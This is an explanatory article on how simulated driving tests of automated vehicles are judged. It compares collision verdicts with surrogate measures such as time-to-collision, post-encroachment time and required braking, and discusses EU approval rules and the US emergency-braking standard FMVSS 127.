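# Pass and Fail Criteria for Simulated Driving Tests: Collisions and Time-to-Collision

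## What a simulated driving test judges, and for whom

A simulated driving test places a vehicle, or part of its software, in a computer model of a road and records how it handles a traffic situation. Carmakers run these tests on driver aids such as automatic emergency braking, but developers of automated driving systems depend on them far more. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within stated operating conditions, without a human driver watching. Road mileage alone is a poor way to show that an ADS is safe. In *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, De Gelder and colleagues (2025) estimate that gathering enough statistical evidence would take on the order of billions of kilometres. In a simulator, engineers can repeat a difficult situation hundreds of times without anyone being hurt in a crash.

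Each test needs a rule that turns the recorded motion into a pass or fail. The simplest is the collision verdict, under which a run fails if the vehicle makes contact with something and passes otherwise. Many engineers think this is too crude. Some prefer near-miss measures from traffic research, such as time-to-collision (TTC), the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present motion. Others compare the vehicle with a model of a human driver in the same situation, and still others hold that a pass should be based only on a large set of tests taken together. Part of this disagreement goes away once it is clear which system is being tested and what decision depends on the result, but the rest is harder to settle.

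### One run, step by step

A run begins with the choice of a situation, for example a car that cuts in ahead on a dual carriageway. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) described such situations at three levels of detail, which later work has largely kept. A functional scenario uses words, for example "a slower car moves from the next lane into the space in front of the ego vehicle". The ego vehicle is the simulated vehicle that the system under test controls. A logical scenario gives ranges instead, say an ego speed between 60 and 130 km/h, a speed between 40 and 120 km/h for the other car, and a gap between 10 and 60 metres. A concrete scenario gives every quantity a single value, so that a simulator can run it. Steps of 10 km/h and 5 metres turn this logical scenario into 792 concrete ones, and halving the steps gives 5,355.

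Suppose the engineer picks a dry, straight road with the ego vehicle at 80 km/h. The other car, at 50 km/h, crosses the lane line 20 metres ahead and stays at 50. These choices still leave some of the motion open. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) separates concrete scenarios that specify attributes, such as the speeds and the gap given here, from concrete scenarios that specify trajectories, which prescribe how everything moves. The difference matters if the other car might react to the ego vehicle, for instance by speeding up when the ego vehicle comes close, because a car on a prescribed trajectory cannot react.

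The simulator then works in small time steps. At each step it gives the system under test simulated sensor data or, in simpler set-ups, a list of the surrounding objects and their true positions. The system returns steering and braking commands. A model of the vehicle's physics moves the ego vehicle, a traffic model moves the other road users, and the next step starts from the new positions. This is closed-loop testing, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, defines as testing in a virtual environment that takes the system's actions into account. In open-loop testing, the system's outputs don't affect what happens next, as when it runs on recorded traffic. A recording can be enough to test an object detector, but it is of little use for testing braking, because the recorded traffic can't respond to it and the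 ego vehicle's recorded motion doesn't change.

During the run, the simulator logs each road user's position, speed and acceleration, and often internal signals such as when the software first detected the other car. Evaluators apply a pass/fail criterion only after the run.

### Why a scenario has no pass mark

The cut-in scenario specifies where the other car goes, but not what the ego vehicle will or should do, so somebody has to set the pass criteria separately. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), which describes a collection of motorway scenarios for testing automated lane keeping, notes that the outcome of a concrete scenario remains hypothetical because the scenario doesn't include the ego vehicle's behaviour.

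*Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) defines a test case as a concrete scenario plus one or more evaluation criteria. Each criterion has a metric, a threshold (or a scale) and an application period. The metric is the measured quantity, such as the time gap, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the ego vehicle's own speed. The threshold is the limit on that quantity, for example half a second, and the application period is when the limit applies.

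The period over which a criterion applies is easy to overlook. When the other car crosses the line, its driver has chosen the 20-metre gap, which is 0.9 seconds at 80 km/h. A criterion that required a one-second gap from that moment would fail every ego vehicle that arrived at 80 km/h, however well it drove. The same limit would be a fair test of whether the system reopens the gap if it applied only from five seconds after the cut-in. Criteria can also apply to a single moment, a whole scenario or a set of scenarios, so a system can pass each run and still fail the set.

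### One cut-in, four systems

In the three runs below, the ego vehicle brakes at a steady 6 m/s², which is hard braking, and only the delay before it starts braking varies. The closing speed at the cut-in is 30 km/h, so without braking the cars would collide after 2.4 seconds. In each run, the object detector reports the other car 0.3 seconds after it crosses the line. The thresholds are illustrative, and the road has a 70 km/h limit.

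| Braking starts after | What happens | Emergency brake: no contact | Adaptive cruise control: time gap never under 0.5 s | Object detector: car reported within 1.2 s | Full ADS: all of these, plus the speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | Closest gap 10.0 m | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 1.5 s | Closest gap 1.7 m | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| 2.0 s | Contact, closing at 20 km/h | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

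An emergency brake is a last resort, so a gap of 1.7 metres counts as a success. Even in the run that ends in contact, braking cut the closing speed from 30 to 20 km/h, which made the crash less severe. *Paving the Roadway for Safety of Automated Vehicles* (2017), an empirical study of how the industry tests, found that the criteria in use included both collision avoidance and the speed remaining at impact. A test engineer who judged runs by impact speed and required a cut of 10 km/h would pass all three.

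Adaptive cruise control, by contrast, is meant to hold a gap while a human driver supervises. If the ego vehicle brakes after 1.5 seconds, it ends up 1.7 metres behind the other car at 50 km/h, a time gap of about a tenth of a second. Drivers would not accept that from a cruise control, even without a collision.

Braking at 6 m/s², the ego vehicle can still avoid contact if it starts within 1.7 seconds of the cut-in. Allowing half a second for the rest of the software and the brakes leaves the object detector a deadline of 1.2 seconds. The detector met that deadline in the run that ended in a crash, so the fault must lie further down the chain. The usual detector scores, precision and recall, do not measure whether a detector meets such a deadline. Precision is the share of reported objects that really exist, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. A detector with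 excellent recall may still miss the one car that the ego vehicle needs to avoid. *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) discusses earlier work showing that neither score can establish whether a detector is good enough for safety.

So we have to decide which cars matter. A common method counts an object as critical if its TTC is below a threshold, and Gamerdinger and colleagues report thresholds from 1 to 4 seconds in the literature. The car in the example has a TTC of 2.4 seconds when it crosses the line. It is critical at once under a 4-second threshold, but under a 1-second threshold a detector could miss it for well over a second without penalty, and by then there would be almost no time left to brake.

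A full ADS has to get all of this right, and it also has responsibilities that fall to a human in the other three cases. One of these is speed, which an emergency brake under test does not choose. The ADS was driving at 80 km/h on a 70 km/h road, so it fails in every row, including the one where it kept a good distance.

### Criteria for parts of a system

Working backwards from the crash to the detector's deadline is an instance of a general method. *Defining Pass-/Fail-Criteria for Particular Tests of Automated Driving Functions* (Klamann, Lippert, Amersbach and Winner, 2019) covers tests of one functional layer of the driving software rather than the whole vehicle. It starts from hazards at the level of the vehicle and breaks them down to the level of the part. In the cut-in, the hazard is hitting the other car. For perception, this becomes a report that comes too late or gives the wrong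 position; for planning, a decision to hold speed; and for the actuators, less braking force than commanded.

If a part has its own criteria, engineers can change the detector without repeating every test of the whole vehicle, and they can drop test cases that check the same thing. But the vehicle can still misbehave when each part meets its specification, because the fault may lie in how the parts work together. In UNICARagil, a German research project that built a modular automated vehicle, the modules did not all use the same definition of the yaw angle, the direction in which the vehicle points. The first design also lacked a function to reconcile two sources of position data, without which the steering error would have grown whenever the two disagreed. Testing each module only against its own specification can miss such faults. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard,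 still requires the final safety validation to be done on the complete vehicle.

### What the verdict is for

If an ADS crashes in just one of the 792 concrete cut-ins, an engineer looking for faults has a useful result. An approval authority counts the crash against the system only if the rules require a vehicle to avoid a crash in that particular cut-in. Someone who wants to predict crashes per million kilometres cannot use the result without knowing the exposure, meaning how often such a cut-in occurs in real driving.

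These purposes call for different criteria. When the aim is to find faults, a strict threshold makes sense, since a false alarm only wastes the time it takes to check a log. The engineer also picks difficult scenarios on purpose, so the share of runs that pass doesn't measure safety on the road.

A team comparing two software versions needs a measure that is sensitive to small changes. Suppose an update increases the braking delay in the cut-in from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Neither version collides, but the closest gap shrinks from 10 metres to 1.7. The team also needs to test both versions in identical traffic. For models with random elements, the European Commission requires manufacturers to make deterministic re-execution possible, which also helps developers make this comparison.

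Type approval is the official decision that a vehicle type may go on the market. Its criteria must be the same for every manufacturer and hold up in a dispute, which favours fixed numbers over an engineer's judgement. Fixed criteria for a single run are less suited to estimating crash rates, because one run cannot show how often crashes happen. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) separates rules that must hold in every test from risk-based rules that one test cannot decide.

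Metrics also have uses other than marking a run. De Gelder and colleagues explain how six kinds are used in the safety framework of SUNRISE, a European research project. Most of them describe the scenarios, not the vehicle's performance. Completeness measures whether a scenario description contains everything a simulator needs. Engineers use dissimilarity to remove near-duplicates when they build a scenario database. When they select tests, criticality (how dangerous the situation is) and complexity help them focus on hard cases, while exposure and coverage keep the selection tied to real driving conditions. High criticality can also be a reason to run a test in a simulator instead of on a test track. After the tests, coverage shows how much of the system's operating conditions they reached, and exposure can serve as a weight in the safety argument. After deployment, criticality metrics can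 help monitor the vehicles in traffic.

The last step in that framework is a pass or fail decision for the system as a whole. De Gelder and colleagues assign no scenario metric directly to this step or to the evaluation of individual tests, which draws on the test cases and their objectives. They also say that criticality metrics do not establish the safety of an ADS by themselves, and that no such metric suits all scenarios. TTC often has a larger role than this. A low TTC can justify running a test or looking closely at its result, but whether it should also decide the result is a separate question.

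### The same spread in law

The European Commission's 2022 rules contain at least five kinds of pass/fail criteria, and which one applies depends on the situation.

Some criteria require the vehicle to avoid a collision outright. A fully automated vehicle must not hit a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, provided nobody has cut in between them. In town and on rural roads, at speeds up to 60 km/h, it must avoid pedestrians crossing in plain view at up to 5 km/h and cyclists crossing in plain view at up to 15 km/h. If a car cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision only when the time-to-collision (TTC) is at least a certain value.

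The rules allow for a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist who crosses from behind an obstruction, provided the vehicle has slowed by at least 20 km/h before impact. A vehicle that passes a row of parked vans at 50 km/h and hits a pedestrian at 30 km/h therefore meets the requirement, while one that passes at 30 km/h and hits the same pedestrian at 15 km/h does not, although the pedestrian is much better off. A separate requirement for anticipatory behaviour around obstructed pedestrians should discourage the faster approach, but it sets no numerical threshold.

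At junctions, a vehicle can fail without coming near a collision. When it turns or crosses in front of traffic that has priority, the TTC of that traffic must not drop below a margin, which is calculated for a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at no more than 3 m/s². At 50 km/h, such a driver needs 53 metres to stop, a distance the car covers in 3.8 seconds at its original speed. The rule protects other people from having to brake hard. A test that checked only for collisions would not do this, because the vehicle would pass if the priority driver braked hard enough to prevent a crash.

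A vehicle can also fail by being too cautious. It must not start emergency braking harder than 5 m/s² for something it could safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. Braking hard for every such object would avoid collisions with anything ahead but put the traffic behind at risk. Further tests cover speed-limit signs, traffic lights, signals from police officers and temporary road works.

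For the system as a whole, rather than individual tests, the rules suggest an indicative acceptance level of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, though manufacturers may justify another measure. Track testing could not confirm a rate that low. The Commission allows simulated runs to support approval but not to be its only basis, and the authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests.

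In March 2026 the European Commission amended these rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself without a driver. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) allows such cars to be approved in unlimited numbers, where the earlier scheme stopped at 1,500 registrations per type per year. The new annex sets aside the graded duties on emergency manoeuvres. A self-parking car must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path in the direction of driving. This duty also covers a pedestrian who steps out from behind a pillar.

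Such an absolute rule is workable because the cars move slowly. The annex caps them at 30 km/h. A car braking at 6 m/s² stops from that speed in 5.8 metres, and from 10 km/h in about 60 centimetres, not counting the delay before the brakes take effect. In effect the rule limits speed near blind corners, because a car that cannot stop within the space it can see can comply only by slowing down. The manufacturer must declare the safety distance, the smallest road user that the system will detect, and a maximum speed suited to the site.

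The annex lists test scenarios, such as an object placed behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp, but leaves the approval authority to set the pass and fail criteria based on the general requirements. Hitting something in the car's path is plainly a failure. The authority has some discretion over how close the car may come to a person standing beside that path and how much it must slow down, so two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same run.

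## How time-to-collision and related measures are calculated

Most of the numbers engineers use to grade a near miss in a simulator come from studies of human drivers at ordinary junctions. Road engineers wanted to know which junctions were dangerous and whether a new layout had helped, and crash records were a slow way to find out. *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique* (Laureshyn and Várhelyi, 2018), an observer's manual from Lund University, describes the problems with these records. Crashes at a single site are so rare that collecting enough of them takes a long time, and by then the traffic has usually changed. The yearly count also varies by chance, even when nothing at the site has changed. Many crashes never reach the police, and police reports usually record the outcome but little about the seconds before it.

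Near misses are far more common than collisions, and observers can watch them happen. A team at General Motors ran the first practical study of them in the late 1960s. Researchers call such an encounter a traffic conflict, meaning that two road users come so close in space and time that they will collide unless somebody brakes, steers or accelerates. Measures computed from the vehicles' motion in these encounters are called surrogate safety measures because they are used to estimate crash risk when no crash occurs. Researchers still dispute how well they do so. Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, proposed time-to-collision (TTC), which became the best known of these measures, as the unit of a scale of danger.

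In *The development of a method for traffic safety evaluation*, Hydén (1987) pictured traffic as a pyramid, with ordinary encounters at the base, slight and then serious conflicts above them, and fatal crashes at the tip. If the proportions between the layers are stable, researchers can estimate the number of crashes by counting conflicts.

In the Swedish technique that grew out of this work, trained observers at a junction note the moment when a road user first brakes or swerves, and estimate two numbers for that moment. Time-to-Accident is the time left before the collision that would have happened without the manoeuvre. Conflicting Speed is the speed of the road user who reacted first. A diagram converts the pair into a severity level, and conflicts above level 26 count as serious. The boundaries between levels are based on a car's ability to stop on dry asphalt, so a faster road user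 needs more time to stay at the same level. In the manual's sample records, a road user who reacted at 32 km/h with 1.1 seconds left is rated level 26, while one who reacted at 11 km/h with only 0.8 seconds left is rated level 25.

This ranking works less well for people outside cars. Drivers brake in more than 90% of their evasive manoeuvres, but cyclists often swerve, and a pedestrian can stop or jump back almost at once. If the pedestrian reacts first, their low walking speed also lowers the severity rating, however fast the car was going. Laureshyn and Várhelyi mention a proposal to always use the motor vehicle's speed instead. A simulated test that uses a severity scale from traffic research can have the same problem.

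### Time-to-collision behind another car

In a simulator nobody has to estimate speeds by eye, since the log contains every position and speed. For one car following another, the formula is

TTC = gap ÷ closing speed

where the gap runs from the front bumper of the ego vehicle to the rear bumper of the car ahead, and the closing speed is the ego vehicle's speed minus the other car's. If the ego vehicle is no faster than the car ahead, TTC is infinite. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, a review of such measures, give a more general definition. A motion model predicts where both road users will be at each future moment, and TTC is the first moment at which the predicted distance between them is zero. If that never happens, TTC is infinite.

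The car-following formula uses the simplest motion model, in which both cars keep their present speed and heading. It doesn't predict what the drivers will do, and in most encounters at least one of them brakes or steers.

In the cut-in from the previous section, TTC starts at 2.4 seconds and drops by one second per second while both cars hold their speed. If the ego vehicle starts braking at 6 m/s² after half a second, TTC falls to 1.9 seconds and then rises.

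If the ego vehicle starts braking only after 1.5 seconds, TTC has already fallen to 0.9 seconds. It keeps falling for another 0.6 seconds, to a minimum of 0.76 seconds, because the gap at first shrinks proportionally faster than the closing speed. The cars come closest about three quarters of a second later, when they are 1.7 metres apart and moving at the same speed, so TTC is infinite. An engineer who read TTC only at that instant would conclude that there was no danger.

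A pass/fail criterion therefore needs a rule for reducing a series of TTC values to one number, usually the minimum over the run. The Swedish observers' Time-to-Accident is the TTC when evasive action starts, which is 0.9 seconds in the late-braking run. Time-to-Accident reflects only how late the reaction came, while the minimum TTC also depends on how hard the vehicle then braked.

A minimum describes a single instant, so a brief dip counts the same as a long stretch at the same low value. Two other measures take duration into account. Time exposed TTC (TET) is the total time that TTC spends at or below a threshold. Time integrated TTC (TIT) also counts how far below the threshold it goes:

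TET = ∫ [TTC(t) ≤ threshold] dt

TIT = ∫ max(0, threshold − TTC(t)) dt

The square bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, the late-braking run has a TET of about 1.8 seconds and a TIT of about 0.94 seconds squared. Both measures are zero for the early-braking run because its TTC never falls below 1.9 seconds.

TET does not distinguish small drops in TTC below the threshold from large ones. One second at a TTC of 1.4 seconds and one second at 0.5 seconds both give a TET of one second, but the TIT is 0.1 in the first case and 1.0 in the second. Both measures can also increase with run length, so runs of different lengths are comparable only after dividing by the duration. Westhofen and colleagues do not name a best way to combine values over time, and call for experiments that compare the options.

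### How hard the vehicle has to brake

TTC does not depend on how fast the two cars are closing, only on the ratio of gap to speed. This is a serious limitation, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) deals with it directly. A car that closes at speed *u* and brakes at a steady rate *a* uses up *u*²/2*a* metres of the gap before the speeds match. Setting that distance equal to the whole gap gives the least braking that avoids contact:

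DRAC = (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × gap) = closing speed ÷ (2 × TTC)

The right-hand form shows that, at any given TTC, the required braking is proportional to the closing speed. The brake threat number (BTN) is the required braking divided by the most braking the vehicle can achieve on that road. If the BTN is above 1, braking alone cannot prevent the collision.

The table covers three situations with the ego vehicle at 30 m/s (108 km/h). It assumes this vehicle can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road and 5 m/s² on a wet one.

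| Car ahead | TTC | DRAC | BTN, dry | BTN, wet | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m ahead, closing at 10 m/s | 1.5 s | 3.3 m/s² | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.5 s |
| 30 m ahead, closing at 20 m/s | 1.5 s | 6.7 m/s² | 0.83 | 1.33 | 1.0 s |
| 5 m ahead, same speed | infinite | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 s |

A minimum-TTC criterion rates the two closing cars as equally dangerous, even though firm braking is enough at 10 m/s and the ego vehicle needs an emergency stop at 20 m/s. On the wet road, even an emergency stop fails at 20 m/s. *Criticality Metrics* (Westhofen, 2026), the catalogue that accompanies the 2022 review, lists a scale on which required braking of 6 m/s² or more counts as emergency braking.

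DRAC is optimistic too, because it assumes the brakes work immediately. If half a second passes before they do, TTC falls to 1.0 second in both situations and DRAC rises to 5 and 10 m/s². The assumed car cannot brake at 10 m/s² on a dry road. The basic formula also assumes that the car ahead holds its speed. If that car is braking and both are still moving when their speeds match, the ego vehicle must decelerate at the basic DRAC plus the other car's deceleration.

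A variant called deceleration to safety time is the braking the ego vehicle needs to match the other car's speed while a chosen time gap still remains. With a required gap of half a second, the car that is 15 metres ahead at 20 m/s must end up at least 10 metres ahead. That leaves only 5 metres for braking, so the required deceleration is 10 m/s². The car that is 30 metres ahead at 10 m/s needs only 5 metres of final spacing, so the required deceleration is 8 m/s². The first encounter is therefore more severe by this measure, although it is milder by DRAC. Both orders are valid because DRAC measures the braking needed to avoid contact, whereas the variant measures the braking needed to keep the chosen time gap.

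In the bottom row of the table, the ego vehicle is only five metres behind another car, and both are travelling at 108 km/h. The closing speed is zero, so TTC is infinite and the other collision measures also show no threat. The danger comes from what the car ahead may do next. If it brakes at 6 m/s² and the ego vehicle brakes just as hard half a second later, they collide 1.9 seconds after the first car began to brake.

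Two kinds of measure cover this case. One is the time gap, which traffic researchers call time headway and which is 0.17 seconds here. According to Westhofen's catalogue, Germany recommends 1.8 seconds and fines drivers below 0.9. The other kind keeps TTC but changes the motion model. Potential time-to-collision assumes that the car ahead brakes while the ego vehicle holds its speed. With braking at 6 m/s², it gives 1.3 seconds for the same five-metre gap. Worst time-to-collision uses the earliest collision among all the movements that either vehicle could make. It misses almost no dangerous encounters, but it also flags many harmless ones, since any two cars near each other could collide if both drivers tried.

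### Crossing paths

Another difficulty with TTC is that, at junctions, a small change in a car's position can switch it from a finite value to infinity. Suppose two cars approach a crossing at right angles, each travelling at 10 m/s and measuring 2 metres wide and 4.5 metres long. Their paths overlap in a 2-metre square. The front of the first car is 20 metres from this square, so it enters after 2.0 seconds and its rear leaves after 2.65 seconds. If the front of the second car is 26 metres away, it arrives after 2.6 seconds and hits the tail of the first, so TTC is 2.6 seconds. If it is 27 metres away, it arrives after 2.7 seconds, the cars miss each other by 0.05 seconds, and TTC is infinite.

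Any sensible driver would consider the two encounters similar. Laureshyn and Várhelyi note that accurate video measurement of conflicts that observers rated serious often shows a tiny time gap rather than a strict collision course. Westhofen and colleagues add that the problem gets worse if the motion model treats each car as a single point, because two points rarely reach the same place at exactly the same time.

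Post-encroachment time (PET) is designed for this situation. Allen, Shin and Cooper (1978), in *Analysis of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, introduced it, and the formula is a simple subtraction:

PET = time when the later road user enters the conflict area − time when the earlier one leaves it

For the near miss at the crossing, PET is 0.05 seconds. The calculation needs no motion model because both times come from the recorded paths. Each encounter has one PET value, which describes what happened in the run. TTC has a value at every instant of a run, and each value is a prediction of a collision that may never happen. The minimum TTC is still a prediction, even though it is selected after the run.

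A drawback of PET is that it reflects whatever the road users did to avoid the collision. Suppose the second car starts 26 metres away, on a collision course, and its driver brakes hard to a halt, waits, and enters the area three seconds after the first car has left. PET is then 3 seconds, as it could be in a crossing where nobody had to brake. A criterion based only on PET would therefore pass an ego vehicle that pulled out in front of somebody with priority, because the other driver prevented the collision. The European Commission's junction rule, which limits the TTC of the priority traffic, does not have this weakness. PET is also undefined if the later road user enters the area before the earlier one has left. It does not take speed into account either, so a one-second margin gives the same PET for two cyclists as for two lorries.

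Predictive encroachment time lies between the two approaches. At each instant, it uses a motion model to predict where the paths will cross, and gives the difference between the predicted arrival times there. In the junction example, it is 0.6 seconds when the second car starts 26 metres away and 0.7 seconds when it starts 27 metres away, whereas TTC jumps from 2.6 seconds to infinity. Predictive encroachment time can be calculated during the run, but its accuracy depends on the motion model.

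### Contact from the side

The car-following formula divides the gap between two cars by their closing speed, both measured along the road. If two cars are side by side in neighbouring lanes, one metre apart and moving at the same forward speed, and one drifts towards the other at half a metre per second, they will touch in two seconds. The formula gives an infinite TTC, however, because their closing speed along the road is zero.

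Two-dimensional versions calculate a second time in the sideways direction. Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, set out a formula that Guo and others had published in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Divide the lengthwise gap by the lengthwise closing speed. Keep the result only if the two vehicles will overlap sideways at that moment.
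2. Divide the sideways gap by the sideways closing speed. Keep the result only if the vehicles will overlap lengthwise at that moment.
3. Take the smaller of the times that remain, or infinity if neither does.

The sideways time-to-collision counts only if the cars would overlap lengthwise at that moment. If the drifting car is also 3 m/s faster than its neighbour, it will be 6 metres further forward after two seconds. A car 4.5 metres long will then be clear of its neighbour, so the sideways time does not count.

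Guo's formula assumes that both vehicles point in the same direction, which is reasonable in a long motorway lane change but wrong in a tight turn or a roundabout. Behera and colleagues remove this restriction by rotating the speed and outline of the vehicle ahead into the ego vehicle's frame of reference. They extend the method to a tractor with a semitrailer, where the two units can point in different directions. They derive the trailer's path from the tractor's, compute a time-to-collision for each unit, and use the smaller. A second version assumes constant acceleration instead of constant speed.

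They tested both versions in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, in 30 runs where a lorry cut in front of a car. The new measures correctly identified 14 of the 15 sideswipes, against 7 for the earlier two-dimensional formula, and their average error in predicting the moment of a sideswipe was about 20% smaller. In one of these runs, the ordinary TTC predicted a collision at first, but it switched to infinity less than a second after the lorry began to move across, because the car was now going to hit the trailer's side instead of its rear.

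This is good evidence that the sideways term is needed for long vehicles. It does not show how often the measures raise a false alarm, because every run ended in a collision. The constant-acceleration version added little in the sample runs, and noise in the estimated acceleration made it fluctuate. Both versions hold the heading fixed, so they project a turning vehicle along a straight line.

### Triggering a brake and judging a run

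With so many measures available, an engineer needs some way to choose. Westhofen and colleagues cover 43 of them and propose a suitability analysis, in which the engineer lists what the task requires, ranks the requirements and strikes out the measures that fail each one in turn. They compare measures on eleven properties. Seven are mostly practical: whether the measure can run live, whether published limits exist for it, which road users and which types of scenario it fits, what data it needs, what kind of scale the result is on, and how it predicts motion. The other four concern quality:

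- Reliability: a small change in the danger produces only a small change in the value. TTC lacks this at the crossing, where one metre moved it from 2.6 seconds to infinity.
- Validity: the value reflects the real probability and severity of a crash.
- Sensitivity: the share of truly critical situations that the measure flags.
- Specificity: the share of harmless situations that it leaves alone.

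A measure that works well for triggering an emergency brake can work badly for judging a test. A brake controller has to decide immediately, using sensor data and a prediction, and only in the situations it was designed for. TTC works well for a car following another on a motorway, because it is quick to compute and few harmless situations there produce a short TTC. After a simulated run, the evaluator has the complete recording and may not need a prediction, but the criterion has to work in every scenario in the test set, including junctions and lane changes. PET can be very useful for evaluating a run, but it cannot trigger a brake because it can only be calculated once the encounter is over.

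Thresholds do not transfer easily between uses either. An emergency brake that acts only when TTC falls to 1.0 second, to avoid disturbing the driver unnecessarily, would fail a test that required the minimum TTC to stay above 1.5 seconds, even if it prevented every collision. Westhofen and colleagues give a similar example with time-to-brake, the time left before braking can no longer avoid a collision. A limit of 0.4 seconds has served to decide whether braking was still a usable emergency manoeuvre, but it would miss many critical scenes in a search through a large database.

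They illustrate the whole procedure with a left turn across oncoming traffic, where the task is to find the most critical versions of the scenario in simulation for use in later tests. They first exclude measures designed for pedestrians or car following. They then exclude TTC, TET, TIT and five others that depend on a predicted collision, because a simple motion model predicts a collision for too little of the manoeuvre. They also exclude the collision verdict, since a yes-or-no result cannot rank scenarios. Fourteen measures remain, including PET, predictive encroachment time, DRAC and BTN.

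The inclusion of DRAC and BTN is debatable. If the motion model predicts no contact, the braking required to avoid contact is zero, so both measures fail when TTC does. In the crossing example with the 27-metre start, DRAC is zero even though PET is only 0.05 seconds. The catalogue does say that DRAC is reliable only where the model can reliably predict whether contact will occur. Most of the ratings are the reviewers' expert judgement, and the reviewers say they found no suitable evidence for many measures. A team that uses the method should treat the ratings as a starting point and check them on its own scenarios.

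The table compares the main measures. All of them can be calculated after a run, but only some during it.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC at one instant | Time left on a collision course | Tailgating at equal speed; narrow misses at crossings; sideways contact | Triggering a warning or brake behind another car |
| Minimum TTC | The worst instant of a run | How long the danger lasted; closing speed; everything that TTC misses | Comparing software versions in the same car-following run |
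| TET | How long TTC stayed at or below a threshold | How far below it went; everything that TTC misses | Comparing runs of equal length |
| TIT | Duration and depth together | Closing speed; everything that TTC misses; its unit has no everyday meaning | Ranking runs of equal length |
| Two-dimensional TTC | Contact from the side as well as from behind | Turning within the prediction; narrow misses | Lane changes and cut-ins, especially with long vehicles |
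| PET | The actual time margin between two crossing road users | Speed; hard braking that created the margin | Judging crossing encounters after the run |
| DRAC | How hard the vehicle must brake | Delay before braking; escape by steering; tailgating at equal speed | Comparing encounters at different closing speeds |
| BTN | Whether braking can still prevent contact | The same as DRAC, plus errors in the assumed grip | Deciding when an emergency brake has to act |
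| Time gap | Exposure to sudden braking by the car ahead | Closing speed | Rules on following distance |

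## The view that a collision should decide

Judging a test by whether a collision occurred requires no choice of limit, unlike the measures in the table above. For TTC alone, the limits in use range from 1 to 4 seconds.

Contact is also the harm that the test is meant to prevent. An engineer who fails a run because TTC fell to 0.9 seconds is predicting that such driving will lead to crashes elsewhere, and researchers still dispute how good these predictions are. Contact means the same thing at a junction, in a lane change and behind a lorry, whereas TTC becomes infinite when two cars miss each other by a few centimetres. Checking for contact requires no motion model and no rule for reducing a run to one number. Two engineers with the same log will normally agree on whether two outlines overlapped, which matters when a carmaker could lose an approval and has every reason to dispute the calculation.

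### The American emergency-braking standard

The plainest example comes from track tests rather than simulation. In 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. In the main tests, the vehicle drives at a dummy car or a pedestrian mannequin and must not touch it. Test speeds go up to 100 km/h, and the pedestrian tests take place both by day and in the dark. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the agency estimates that the standard will save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen about 24,000 injuries a year.

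FMVSS 127 does not prescribe when or how hard a car must brake. Its original wording required braking when a collision with the car ahead was "imminent", and carmakers petitioned for a definition. NHTSA (2024) instead removed the word from the track-test requirement, because contact with the dummy decides that test anyway. A usable definition would probably have been something like a TTC threshold, and every manufacturer would have had to design to it. US law requires safety standards to be stated in objective terms, and whether a car hit a dummy is about as objective as a criterion can be.

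### Whether to allow a gentle touch

Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. With that allowance, the best vehicle in the agency's 2023 tests would have passed all of them. It hit the dummy only in three of the five tests in which the car ahead braked, at about 5 km/h or less. The companies also argued that NHTSA had already accepted contact at such speeds, since the standard does not require the brake to work at 10 km/h or below.

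NHTSA replied that these are different situations. Systems have trouble with tight manoeuvres at very low speed, as in a crowded car park, and a driver moving that slowly has more time to step in. Neither point is a reason for a system already braking from 50 km/h to release the brakes at 10 km/h.

NHTSA's main reason for not allowing contact was injuries. It says that "striking a person with a vehicle is unacceptable at any speed", and estimates that a pedestrian struck at up to 5 mph (8 km/h) has a 75% chance of a minor injury, a 4% chance of a moderate one and a 1% chance of a more serious one. By its calculation, allowing low-speed contact would add 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate ones, 3 serious ones and one death a year, at a cost of $179 million. The evidence on contact between cars is weaker. NHTSA estimates a 21.9% chance of a minor injury when cars touch at a closing speed of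 10 mph (16 km/h), but admits that its data on slow rear-end crashes produce some implausible results.

The $179 million is 4.9% of the benefit that NHTSA expects from pedestrian braking, so a standard with the allowance would keep about 95% of that benefit. The argument for zero contact therefore depends on the cost of gaining the other 5%.

Carmakers think a no-contact rule makes cars less safe in other situations. To be sure of never touching the dummy, a system has to brake earlier, when it is less certain that a collision is coming. The car will then sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may run into it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade body, submitted simulations of a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstruction. In one of them, the vehicle had to respond within 0.35 seconds, faster than a human driver behind it could react. NHTSA answered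 that nobody had shown that false braking would become more common, that the standard's benefits are 17 to 21 times its costs, and that it can use its powers over safety defects against systems that brake unnecessarily. However, NHTSA assumed in its own analysis that the rate of false braking would stay the same, and neither side had measured how a no-contact rule affects that rate.

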